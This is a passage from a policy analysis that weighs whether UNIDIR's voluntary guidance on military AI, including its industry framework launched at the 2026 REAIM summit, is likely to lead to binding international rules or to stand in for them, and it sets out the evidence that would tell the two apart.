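The code did become binding in a different way, without an international treaty, though only for some companies. A Swiss law that took effect in 2015 requires security companies that operate abroad from Switzerland to sign the code. The Geneva research centre DCAF, which specialises in how states govern their security forces, helped with both the document and the code, while UNIDIR again had no leading role.

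### What three cases cannot prove

Each of these histories is well known because it led to something. A fair sample would also include forgotten voluntary codes and treaty proposals abandoned before any meeting. Shaffer and Pollack similarly criticize other scholars for drawing too many of their examples of soft and hard law working together from cases where the United States and the European Union agreed.

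The cases also can't show what would have happened without voluntary guidance. In the cyber case, states might have negotiated a treaty, or they might have had no rules and no forum. None of the three cases is a clear example of a voluntary text becoming a treaty. The ozone and bribery agreements come closer, but they do not concern weapons that governments think they may need to win a war.

The three cases show that weak rules do not always satisfy the people who want strong ones, and that a long period of voluntary work does not always end in a treaty.

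### UNIDIR's framework for industry

The Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain is the best example of the Centre's voluntary work, though it predates the Centre. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched it at the REAIM summit in February 2026, before its text was ready. According to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the summit, UN representatives gave the go-ahead there to develop the voluntary measures. UNIDIR was still consulting companies and investors in October.

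UNIDIR leads the drafting and has invited governments, companies, academics and civil society to take part. Contributors include Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation. Others have chosen not to appear on the public list. Contributing does not commit anyone to follow the result.

The anonymity is a weakness because a defence ministry that wants to use the framework cannot tell whether a maker of targeting software helped to write the advice on such software. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) warns that companies' involvement in policymaking can become undue influence over norms and standards, and that states may not decide independently even when they have formal control. States do not have even formal control over this framework, because it belongs to UNIDIR.

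The guidelines are for companies that develop AI for armed forces, but UNIDIR also wants them to show governments how to buy military AI responsibly. The guidelines are meant to cover system design, data, testing, and maintenance after delivery. UNIDIR's *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (2026) argues that governments need a shared framework for industry because companies make the design choices that shape military AI long before anyone uses it.

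*Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026), a post on the ICRC's blog, gives an example of such a choice: the threshold at which software classifies something as a target. Suppose a program marks a vehicle as a military truck once its confidence score reaches 80 per cent. If the developer lowers the threshold, the program will find more trucks, but it will also wrongly mark more buses as military trucks.

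UNIDIR's early description of the framework lists topics but no detailed commitments. Under a detailed commitment on testing, for example, a company might agree to test the threshold in realistic conditions, repeat the test after each major update, and tell the buyer how often the program is wrong. The closest equivalent in the set of elements is its list of ways to reduce risk during a weapon's life, which is based on the idea that people should understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

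| Text | Who has the duty | What it asks | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIDIR's framework | Companies that choose to follow it | Responsible testing, and support after delivery | Nothing in law, though the company's reputation may suffer |
| Set of elements | States, but only where existing law already obliges them | Steps to reduce risk, so that people can understand the weapon's use and effects | No separate penalty; a state that breaks the law of war is responsible under that law |
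| A CCW protocol with the same wording | States that join it | The same steps, as a legal duty | Other parties can accuse the state of breaking the protocol |
| A purchase contract that copies the framework | The supplier | Whatever tests the contract specifies | The buyer can demand repairs, withhold payment or go to court |

Unlike the set of elements, the framework would also apply to programs that only suggest targets to an officer. A contract is probably the quickest way to give the guidance legal force for these programs.

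The overlap is more delicate for autonomous weapons. UNIDIR justifies the framework on the grounds that companies' decisions affect reliability and predictability. Delegations removed both words from the set of elements before adopting it, along with the references to design and development. The framework therefore covers topics that governments dropped from their text in September. UNIDIR had begun the work in January, so it did not design the framework as a replacement. But governments that opposed the deleted wording can now argue that it belongs in industry guidelines, while those that supported it can use the finished guidelines to show that companies are able to comply.

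The second use has a precedent in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the voluntary principles on which the framework is meant to build. Global Rights Compliance (2025), a legal organisation, notes that the European Union has turned them into legal obligations through its directive on corporate due diligence. That took more than a decade, and the directive largely leaves out what happens to weapons after a government has approved their export. *Human rights due diligence within the arms industry* reports that the arms sector maintains the principles do not apply to it, because of its special position and its close ties to the governments that export its products. Voluntary standards may therefore become binding more slowly in the arms sector than in other industries.

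### The conditions applied to the Centre

Under Abbott and Snidal's conditions, the Centre's guidance has a better chance of leading to binding rules where governments are unsure how a rule would work. The clearest example is the legal review of modified weapons, because a threshold for review that had worked in trials would make a binding rule less risky for everyone. By the same reasoning, the guidance is unlikely to lead to a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the governments that oppose a ban already understand how it would work.

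Shaffer and Pollack's conditions are much less favourable. Powerful states disagree about military AI even when nothing is binding. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that only about a third of the countries at the February summit agreed to its declaration, and that the United States and China did not. Some attendees blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, which technical guidance would not resolve. States can also choose among many forums. Sweijs and Romansky's *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024) described a "crowded landscape" two years before the Centre opened.

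Shaffer and Pollack expect governments to use soft law against hard law in these circumstances, but the evidence so far is mixed. Russia has opposed the main voluntary texts as well. The United States promoted voluntary measures, including its own political declaration on military AI, while resisting a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it has since suspended work on that declaration and turned against the UN resolutions. More often, one voluntary text has contributed to another. For example, *Responsible by Design* (2025) is the report of GC REAIM, an international commission that the Dutch government set up, and heise online found that the 2026 summit's final document partly reflected the commission's work. This fits Abbott and Snidal's view that states may simply prefer soft law, and is a slower and less deliberate form of substitution than the one Shaffer and Pollack describe.

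The Centre's work could also become harder if its papers gain influence. Shaffer and Pollack describe how Codex, an international body that sets voluntary food standards, became more contentious once governments realised that its standards could be used against them in trade disputes. Diplomats may speak freely at a UNIDIR workshop because the discussion has no consequences for their governments. If the expert group started taking its wording from the Centre's papers, Russia and the United States would have good reason to dispute those papers too, and companies would have more reason to shape them.

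### Evidence that would tell support from substitution

The next two years will provide better evidence than the Centre's first six months. The expert group has a mandate until late 2028. The First Committee's resolution of October 2026 also provides for structured dialogues on military AI in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. According to SIPRI, states are due to discuss there what policy outcomes they want.

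| Where to look | Evidence of support | Evidence of substitution |
|---|---|---|
| The expert group's drafts | Delegations adopt wording or a threshold from the Centre's work | Delegations cite the Centre's guidance as a reason to leave a subject out |
| Governments' positions | A government uses the Centre's training or guidance and then asks for binding rules it had not sought before | A government that backed negotiations stops doing so and points to its national strategy or the industry framework |
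| The structured dialogues | States use the Centre's papers to decide on recommendations | States let the dialogues lapse because the Centre's Forum already covers the subject |
| The industry framework | Parliaments or defence ministries copy it into laws and contracts | Companies and ministries cite it to argue against such laws |

Attendance figures, or another refusal of a treaty by Russia or the United States, would show very little about whether voluntary guidance leads to binding rules. The positions of undecided governments would be better evidence.

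Even for those governments, public statements are imperfect evidence. A foreign ministry that has lost interest in a treaty for other reasons, such as a new war or a change of government, may still cite UNIDIR's guidelines because they sound respectable. One government changing its position would therefore prove little. Chance would be a much less likely explanation if several undecided governments moved in the same direction soon after adopting the Centre's guidance, while comparable governments did not.
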